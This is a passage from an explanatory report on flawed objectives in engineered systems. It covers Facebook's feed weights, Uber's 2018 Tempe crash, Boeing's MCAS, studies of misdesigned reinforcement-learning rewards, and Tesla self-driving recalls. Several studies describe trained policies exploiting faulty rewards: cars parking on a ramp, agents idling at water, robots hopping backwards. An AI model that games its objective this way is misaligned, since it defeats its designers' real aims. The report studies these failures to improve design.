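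According to Merrill and Oremus, one staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Hagey and Horwitz reported that political parties in Europe had told the company they were posting more negative material because of the 2018 change.

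Facebook then cut the weight of the angry reaction to 4 points in 2018 and the weight of reactions to 1.5 points in 2020. In September 2020, it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Merrill and Oremus reported that after the last cut, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

That last result is better evidence of the weight's effect than the 2019 finding. Angry reactions and bad content could be linked whatever the weight was, since people may get angry at bad posts. A change in what users saw after Facebook changed the weight suggests that the weight itself had an effect, although the company made other changes in the same year. Facebook told the Wall Street Journal that social divisions had been growing long before the company existed and that a ranking change was not their source. The documents do not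 contradict this, because they concern what the feed showed rather than the causes of social division.

Setting one weight to zero also leaves the others unchanged. In the invented example, the scandal loses 100 points but still outscores the photo 310 to 160, because most of its points come from comments.

### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and was under the control of self-driving software that the group was developing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

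| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving, outside the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
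| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; too late to steer; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
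| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The slight loss of speed before the alarm was a coincidence: the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 m/s³. For one second, or until the human operator took over, the software held off braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. If the danger remained, the software braked within those limits, but only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

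Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could have made the car brake violently when it didn't need to. That was a reasonable concern, since a car that stops suddenly on a busy road may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be reasonable from a technical perspective, but it criticised Uber for combining this with not braking when a crash could no longer be avoided.

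A rough calculation shows how these settings worked together. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If Uber had removed the delay and the ban on braking to soften a crash but kept the jerk limit, braking would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time left. The car would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. If the jerk limit had instead been 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. A reviewer who looked only at the one-second delay might have concluded, correctly, that it made little difference in a case like this.

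The software lost much more time before the delay began. It had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object that had not yet moved. It also was not designed to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

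People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed roads in this way. Operators told investigators that they often encountered such pedestrians, and the company's training included dummies that moved out in front of the car. Uber also knew that operators looked at their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine. The software still depended on the operator to brake in an emergency and gave her no warning when suppression began.

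On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which it linked to drug use.

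Two other safeguards were missing. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but independent tests in Britain with a real car and a dummy also showed a large benefit.

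The other safeguard was a second operator in the car. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both operators' tasks to one person, because a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events and the change let the company run more cars. Each decision had a technical or practical reason but removed a safeguard that another decision relied on. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations had the duties of a safety manager. Nobody had the sole job of examining what would happen if the software delayed braking while the Volvo system was off and the only operator was looking down.

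Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, preserved objects' tracking history and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It reduced the suppression period in steps, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but a car has more time to react at 25 mph, so this does not show how the software would have behaved at 45 mph. A new safety department took over operator training, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop.

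The NTSB also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for road vehicles, to require safety self-assessments from companies that test such systems. NHTSA acknowledged the recommendation in a 2020 letter. Uber had published its first voluntary assessment in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX updated an airliner first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different place on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing first considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser,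 the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. Dominic Gates and Mike Baker of the Seattle Times reported in June 2019 that the original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if sensors measured both a steep angle to the air and a high load. In 2016, after test flights showed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight, removed the load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had worked from a safety assessment that still gave the lower figure.

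The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. With the load condition gone, a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The crew of the previous day's flight had encountered the same fault and switched off power to the stabiliser, but did not mention this in their maintenance report. On 10 March 2019, MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX four times after another false reading, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

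The account of who knew what comes mainly from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its harshest judgements may deserve some caution. But much of its evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and the findings of other reviews, which readers can assess for themselves.

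One email from June 2013, about three years before the enlargement, records a meeting at which Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabiliser, and to keep using the name MCAS internally. They consulted an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf and is supposed to put the public's interests first. The representative agreed with the plan.

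Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its staff had repeatedly named it to regulators and customers and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing did not conceal the system's existence from regulators, but objected to how Boeing presented it. Outside reviews give this objection some support. An international panel of aviation authorities found that separate groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it difficult for any of them to see what the whole system could do. FAA technical staff would not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

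The panel thought that if the FAA's technical staff had understood these details, they would probably have asked for a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. It also thought the paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move when they pull back on the control column. This same fault made the crashes very hard to avoid.

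Pilots knew even less about MCAS. In early 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the flight crew manual, arguing that it worked only far outside normal flight. The extension to low speed weakened that argument. Boeing had also considered an MCAS failure light but rejected it in favour of the existing Speed Trim light. A Boeing email from May 2014 had classed an MCAS failure as minor if pilots received a warning and major if they did not. After the Lion Air crash, neither Boeing's first bulletin to pilots nor the FAA's emergency directive the next day mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November 2018, four months before the second crash.

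The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, following regulators in China, Europe and Canada, and let it fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had rewritten MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. The new version acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In effect, Boeing restored the second condition and tight limit on authority that the original design had in some form.

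### What a second reader could have seen

It helps to ask what an engineer from outside the team would have needed in order to catch the problem in each case before the change took effect. Hindsight makes this question too easy, because an investigator starts from a known failure and looks for the line that caused it, while a reviewer may face hundreds of lines that look equally harmless.

At OpenAI, reading the edit might not have helped much. Minus signs are easy to miss in a refactor, and a reader who noticed that the penalty had changed sign twice might have concluded that everything cancelled out. Running the code on two sentences would have been a better check, and would have required no special knowledge of language models.

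Facebook's weights were easy to read, and an employee, in effect the second reader, predicted the problem from the numbers alone. But predicting that a problem is possible does not establish how large it will be or whether it outweighs the benefits. The company could have compared what two groups of users saw under different weights before applying the new ones to everyone. It would also have needed a rule requiring someone to act on the results, since about a year passed between its data scientists' findings and the final cut.

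Someone reading the braking rule at Uber would have found that it paused braking for a second, and a sensible reason for the pause. The useful question was who would brake during that second. The answer depended on the missing alert, the disabled Volvo system and the decision to remove the second operator, none of which appeared in the rule. Finding such connections is the purpose of an impact analysis, the step in a change procedure that traces which other functions and hazards a change may affect. The question would have come up again in autumn 2017, when Uber removed the second operator from the car, even though that change required no software edit.

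At Boeing, a comparison of the old and new MCAS designs would have shown that a limit had more than quadrupled and a safety condition was gone. An engineer would hardly have needed a simulation to see that this called for a new safety assessment. Aviation also had rules for approving changes and people to apply them, so MCAS did go through review, unlike a developer's private adjustment to a weight. But the representative who approved the description of MCAS worked for Boeing, and the FAA's staff received details of the system in pieces. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, even the programme's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. When the FAA examined the paperwork after the Lion Air crash, it concluded that an independent reviewer could not have assessed the system properly from the safety assessment alone.

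## Studies of reward tuning by trial and error, 2021–2023

The OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Boeing cases became public because something went visibly wrong, so they are little help in judging how often hand-tuned objectives contain faults. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers looked for faults without relying on accidents. One team checked the reward functions in published work on self-driving cars, another watched 30 people write a reward function for a small task, and a third trained systems on nine reward functions with known faults.

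### Driving rewards in published research

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Knox and colleagues included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected venues for autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten papers for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

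Eight teams explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error.

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first five checks indicates a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that they preserve the best policy | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; 8 of these were among the ten studied closely, and none of the 8 discussed a guarantee |
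| 2. Order of preference | A clearly worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than parking even at a crash rate people would not accept | 9 of 9 failed |
| 4. Loopholes | The trained system behaves badly because the reward pays for it | One example, no count |
| 5. Missing terms | The reward omits an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 failed |
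| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designers tuned the reward by watching trained systems | 8 of 8 who answered |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Some of these results are more informative than others. For the fifth check, Knox and colleagues wrote their own list of what a driving reward should cover, including passenger experience and obeying the law, a task they call highly subjective. A team studying one junction had little reason to cover the whole list. Deciding which terms count as shaping also takes judgement, and two more papers were borderline.

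Shaping can still do harm. One of the rewards deducted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another rewarded a car in a racing game for staying near the middle of the track, and its designers reported that the car missed the best racing line partly for that reason. This was the only loophole the review found, and Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had already removed the obvious ones, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will fix the reward. If so, the faults left in a tuned reward are mostly ones that its designer couldn't see by watching the car.

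The second check needs only arithmetic to compare the scores of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher. The table shows six of the nine, with assumed values for details such as route length.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
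|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point for every metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, it deducts only 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, the same amount the car gains by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. A car that crashes halfway through its journey keeps the points from the first half and loses only the chance to gain more in the second.

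In all six rows, arriving safely scores highest, so a car that can arrive safely gains nothing by crashing. The order of crashing and staying put matters when the car could stay put but can't be sure of arriving safely if it drives. The planner in the van example faced the same kind of choice between passing and waiting.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The third check is to calculate the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 100 for each crash. A parked car scores 0, and so does a car that crashes once every 100 km, because it earns 100 points and loses 100. If the car crashes any less often, driving scores higher than parking. A developer who chose −100 because it looked like a severe penalty has therefore accepted a crash every 100 km, perhaps without noticing.

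Published rewards take more work, because a stationary car may lose points too. Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and parking score the same:

score for parking = p × (score for arriving) + (1 − p) × (score for crashing)

For example, the junction reward deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and gives 1 point for reaching the other side. A safe crossing takes about four seconds and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1. The equation then gives p = 0.835, so a car that crashes in about one crossing in six scores the same as a car that never crosses. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, that crash rate is equivalent to one collision every 110 metres.

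The reward for driving through a crowd was the strictest of the nine, and a car breaks even under it with one collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared this with police-reported crashes among US drivers aged 16 and 17, and estimated that being drunk multiplies these drivers' risk by 37. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still break even under the strictest reward. These ratios imply roughly one crash every 2,000 km for a drunk teenager and one every 75,000 km for a sober one. Under the invented reward above, a car could crash about 20 times as often as the drunk teenager and still break even. The penalty in that reward would have to rise from 100 points to about 75,000 for the break-even point to match the sober teenager's crash rate.

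The figure of 1.02 km depends on several assumptions. The parked car loses 120 points because Knox and colleagues assume it waits out a two-minute limit. With a one-minute limit, the break-even distance would be about 3.2 km. The preprint also gives the score for crashing in the crowd as −515.71, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, the value that leads to 1.02 km. The human figures leave out unreported minor bumps, while a simulator registers every contact. Knox and colleagues also ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. These problems make the comparison rough, but halving the time limit changes the answer only by a factor of three, while the gap is a factor of 2,000. The racing game is a fair exception, since its designers never meant it to meet road-safety standards.

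Developers also have a practical reason to set low crash penalties. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and if it loses 75,000 points for each crash, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They did not test either remedy in the review. The second would at least require the developer to write down the true value, which tuning the rewards never did.

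*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but it considered the eight checks difficult to apply. It argues that driving is too complex for anyone to verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour. This is a good objection to the search for loopholes, but it applies much less to the comparison between crashing and parking, which takes a few lines of arithmetic and found a fault in seven of the nine rewards.

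### Thirty people and a small grid

Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of tuning rewards by trial and error. Three of them then helped study these consequences directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then gave a separate task to 30 people from four US research universities and watched them work for an hour.

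The task takes place on a small grid, with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the squares. At each step, the agent can move, eat or drink, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The aim is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The ten people with the best-performing agents would each get a $10 bonus.

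A correct reward function was easy to write. It gave 1 point for every step on which the agent was fed and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties, and on average they tried about four different sets of reward values.

Booth and colleagues used an exact planning method to compute a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward, so that unlucky training could not affect the results. They compared each policy's performance with that of the correct reward's policy. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, therefore failed to encode the task.

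Eleven of those 16 worked in the easier layout, so a designer who happened to train and watch an agent there would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers made the grid smaller after the first 12 participants struggled, and the failure rate fell from 8 in 12 to 8 in 18. The rewards failed more often when the agent had to walk farther between food and water.

### Why judging each step misleads

Most participants made the same mistake of choosing the four numbers to match how good it was to be in each situation. One participant gave 1 point to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which seemed best, and −1 to being both, which seemed worst. Being only hungry seemed better than being only thirsty, so these got 0.3 and −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds reasonable.

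Training raises the total reward over the whole run, so the agent's behaviour depends on how many steps it spends in each situation on the way to another. The following sums simplify the task slightly by assuming that food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and that the agent gets thirsty only after eating for ten steps.

| What the agent does | Steps | Points per step | Total |
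|---|---|---|---|
| Walks from the water to the food, hungry | 9 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Eats until it gets thirsty | 10 | +1.0 | +10.0 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Whole trip | 28 | | +3.7 |
| Stays at the water and drinks instead | 28 | +0.3 | +8.4 |

This trip is lucky, because about 61% of the time the agent will get thirsty before it reaches the food. Even so, it earns less than half as much as standing still. Under the correct reward, the trip would earn 10 points and standing still would earn nothing. The problem is the small bonus of 0.3, which the agent can collect on every step without ever eating, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle could collect points for progress by riding in circles.

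Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants weighed up situations in this way, while 30% mentioned rewards accumulating. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but the same participant's reward function gave that situation 0.5 points. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under that function was to stay at the water.

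A reviewer who checked only whether the four numbers were in a sensible order could easily have approved them. The reviewer would have found the fault by adding up the points for two complete runs, as Knox and colleagues did with the parked car and the crash.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also encode the task correctly but suit only the system its designer tested it on. Booth and colleagues call such a reward overfitted, meaning that it works well with one algorithm or group of settings but another reward would work better across a wider range.

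They tested 5,196 rewards for the grid task with the same learning algorithm and different settings. The rankings of the rewards at discount factors (γ) of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Ignoring ties, the two rankings put any two rewards in the same order about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the system's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11.

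The discount factor has such a large effect because it changes how much a distant reward is worth. With γ at 0.99, food nine steps away keeps 91% of its value. With γ at 0.8, it keeps 13%, so a small bonus close by can easily outweigh it. Changing γ may therefore change which behaviour is best, even when the reward function stays the same.

How well a reward worked also depended on the algorithm. The researchers took 107 rewards that participants had written and trained agents on them with four standard algorithms. One reward worked well with DDQN and hardly at all with A2C. Because they had picked this pair for its extreme difference, they ran it another 30 times. The gap shrank by almost half but remained large, with the agent fed for about 28 steps per run under DDQN and 3 under A2C.

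Of the 30 participants in Booth and colleagues' study, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layout. Booth and colleagues report that 15 of these 22 (68%) overfitted their rewards. One participant's early reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per run with DDQN, while the reward they submitted kept it fed for 0.2 steps.

The 68% figure for overfitting is less reliable than the 53% figure. A participant counted as overfitting if any earlier reward function beat the final one by 20,000 fed steps with any of three algorithms. That margin averages only four steps out of 200 per run over 5,000 training runs, and participants who tried more reward functions had more chances to meet it. The test also left out each participant's own algorithm and settings, so it shows that those counted as overfitting had discarded a reward function that would have done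 better in a different setup, but not that their final choice did better in their own.

Knox and colleagues suspect that designers keep training runs short while they tune the reward function, then train for much longer with the reward they choose. If so, nobody sees how the fully trained system behaves until the tuning is over.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues planted faults in nine reward functions and scored the trained systems by the true aim. Besides the traffic simulations described earlier, they used a model of a city's response to COVID-19, a simulator that doses insulin for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Depending on the task, the largest network they trained was between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

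| Task | Fault in the reward | Kind of fault | Did the true score fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too low | Weight | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too low | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Weight on health too low | Weight | No | – |
| *Riverraid* | Weight on smooth movement too low | Weight | No | – |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
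| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong measure | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Too narrow | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the four wrong weights did harm by this measure, compared with four of the other five faults. Pan and colleagues constructed the nine cases themselves, so one in four is not an estimate of how often real weight errors are harmful. The formulas don't show that a low penalty for lane changes matters more than a low penalty for acceleration; the researchers found this out by training.

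Whether a weight is labelled harmless also depends on the test. Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, but in *Riverraid* they also varied the length of training. The faulty score and the true score rose together at first, but with further training the faulty score kept rising while the true one fell. A developer who stopped early would have approved the weight, as Knox and colleagues' concern about short tuning runs would predict. In a separate exercise, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic, and found problematic ones under both of the faulty traffic weights. Those labels ranked policies relative to one another, so they do not contradict the table, but they are a reason to read "No" as "no clear decline" rather than "safe".

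Whether two of the cases count as harmful depends on what one takes the true aim to be. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true aim was to minimise the patient's costs, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. A patient with good insurance might prefer the treatment Pan and colleagues call misaligned. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. It did badly only because the true aim also included avoiding the political harm of restricting people before they could see a reason for it.

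### The same reward with a larger network

The highway merge, where larger networks parked the car on the ramp, does not have this ambiguity. Parking increases the reward when the reward is average speed instead of commuting time. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on a 2-kilometre stretch of highway and one is waiting to join.

| | Merge | Stay on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 23 m/s | 25 m/s |
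| Speed of the joining car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 22.9 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average travel time after ten minutes | 88 seconds | 105 seconds and rising |

The stationary car's speed can't drop below zero, so it can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, and the small gain for 20 other cars outweighs that. Its travel time keeps growing without limit while it sits there. The two measures agree only while every car is moving.

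Pan and colleagues saw the behaviour change abruptly at a certain network size rather than getting gradually worse. The same happened in three of the other cases. A developer who tested a few small networks and extrapolated from the results would have expected a larger one to be fine. In another traffic test, the trigger was more precise control over acceleration, which left the faulty score about the same but reduced the true one.

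A team could approve a reward after watching a small network merge smoothly, then see the reward fail a year later when they move to a larger network. The reward was wrong from the start, but a rule that requires a review whenever someone changes the formula would not apply, because nobody changed it. The team would have to repeat the tests after any change to the network, the algorithm, its settings or the length of training.

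Two plausible checks would have missed some of these faults. The first tests whether the substitute measure rises and falls with the true one. It did in most of the cases, including some where the true score later collapsed. The second compares a new policy's actions with those of an older, trusted policy. Pan and colleagues tried three detectors of this kind on five of the faulty rewards, and each scored below 60% on at least one reward, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

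### Do these results apply to companies?

These studies may have little bearing on industry. Most of the driving papers described experiments in simulators, with no plans to use the resulting policies on a road. Of the 30 participants in the grid study, 29 were students and one was a postdoctoral researcher, and all had an hour to finish. Pan and colleagues introduced the faults themselves. A company that builds robotaxis has thousands of recorded situations to test against, engineers whose job is to tune objectives, and a strong incentive to avoid mistakes.

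This objection is right about the percentages, which do not show that 53% of the rewards at a car company are invalid. The 92% figure comes from a survey of only 24 practitioners and concerns how they work rather than how often they fail. The first two studies are also not fully independent, since they share three authors and a link to Bosch as sponsor or employer.

This is a weaker reason to expect industrial rewards to be sound. The grid task had four numbers, a known correct answer and no risk to anyone. A driving reward may have a dozen coefficients, and there is no agreed formula for good driving to compare it with. A company's larger test set helps with rare situations if someone has thought to include them, but not with a low crash penalty that nobody has converted into kilometres per crash.

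*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used the same grid task again with 11 practitioners, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had 11 practitioners tune weights for a simulated Moon landing. Both tested an aid for comparing rewards, so neither repeated Booth and colleagues' measurement of how often people get a reward wrong. There seem to be no published counts from inside companies.

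The most recent study, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, tested systems in which a language model writes a reward, a program trains a policy on it, and the model revises the reward based on the result. After the first rounds, most revisions adjusted the reward's coefficients rather than its structure, and the gains shrank. The researchers also tested 30 ways of improving the process, such as giving the model a summary of earlier results, and only four clearly helped.

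Two of the researchers then watched videos of the trained policies. Among 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and they judged that all nine moved unnaturally. To check whether training was to blame, the team wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both scored about as well as the nine policies. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, which other researchers had written.

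In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Raters' judgments of whether a task had succeeded had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 for these assistance tasks. The researchers attributed the difference to quantities such as contact force, which are hard to see on video. The exact correlations may not hold up, because there were only two raters, both from the research team. But a developer who judges a reward by watching the robot has the same difficulty whether a person or a language model wrote the reward. A force limit in the test software would catch excessive force that the video doesn't show.

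## Changes to self-driving software on public roads, 2021–2026

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA, usually with a description of the fault, a timeline and a remedy. The remedy is now often a wireless update, so a recalled car may not need to go to a garage. These recall reports are the best public source on how changes to driving software go wrong on the road. However, manufacturers write the reports themselves, and they describe what the cars did without including the cost functions behind it.

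Tesla has filed such reports for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system in its cars that handles some driving tasks while a human driver supervises. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has filed them for its driverless taxis.

### A Tesla release withdrawn within a day

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of FSD to the customers who were testing it. The next morning, some of them reported that their cars were giving false collision warnings and braking for no reason. Within hours, according to the timeline in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the others, it had switched off the warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or done both. By that evening, its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction, which they tested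 overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. When Tesla filed its report on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the corrected software. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

This was a software bug, and nothing in Tesla's account suggests that anyone had edited an objective. The update disrupted communication between two chips when a car left a standby mode in which one of them is inactive. The video-processing neural networks on that chip then ran irregularly and could calculate negative speeds for other vehicles.

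Tesla did not explain how a negative speed leads to braking, but an invented example suggests how it could. When one car follows another at a distance of 30 metres and both travel at 25 m/s, the gap stays the same. But if the rear car's software calculates the front car's speed as −5 m/s, the gap seems to be closing at 30 m/s, with a crash one second away. Emergency braking is the right response to those numbers, so an engineer who reviewed only the braking rule would have found nothing wrong with it.

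Switching off emergency braking prevented it from responding to false alarms, but also to real hazards. Uber had accepted a similar trade-off in the car that crashed in Tempe. Tesla's cars went without emergency braking for a day or two, with customers at the wheel. NHTSA said it would keep talking to Tesla to make sure the company promptly acknowledged and addressed any defect, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error* (2021).

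Tesla corrected the fault quickly, but only after customers had found it on public roads. Waking a test car from standby and then driving it near other vehicles might have revealed the fault earlier.

### Rolling through stop signs

A year earlier, on 20 October 2020, Tesla had given the FSD testers a function called "rolling stop". It let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, without stopping. By January 2022 the function was on 53,822 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

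- the FSD profile settings had the function switched on;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

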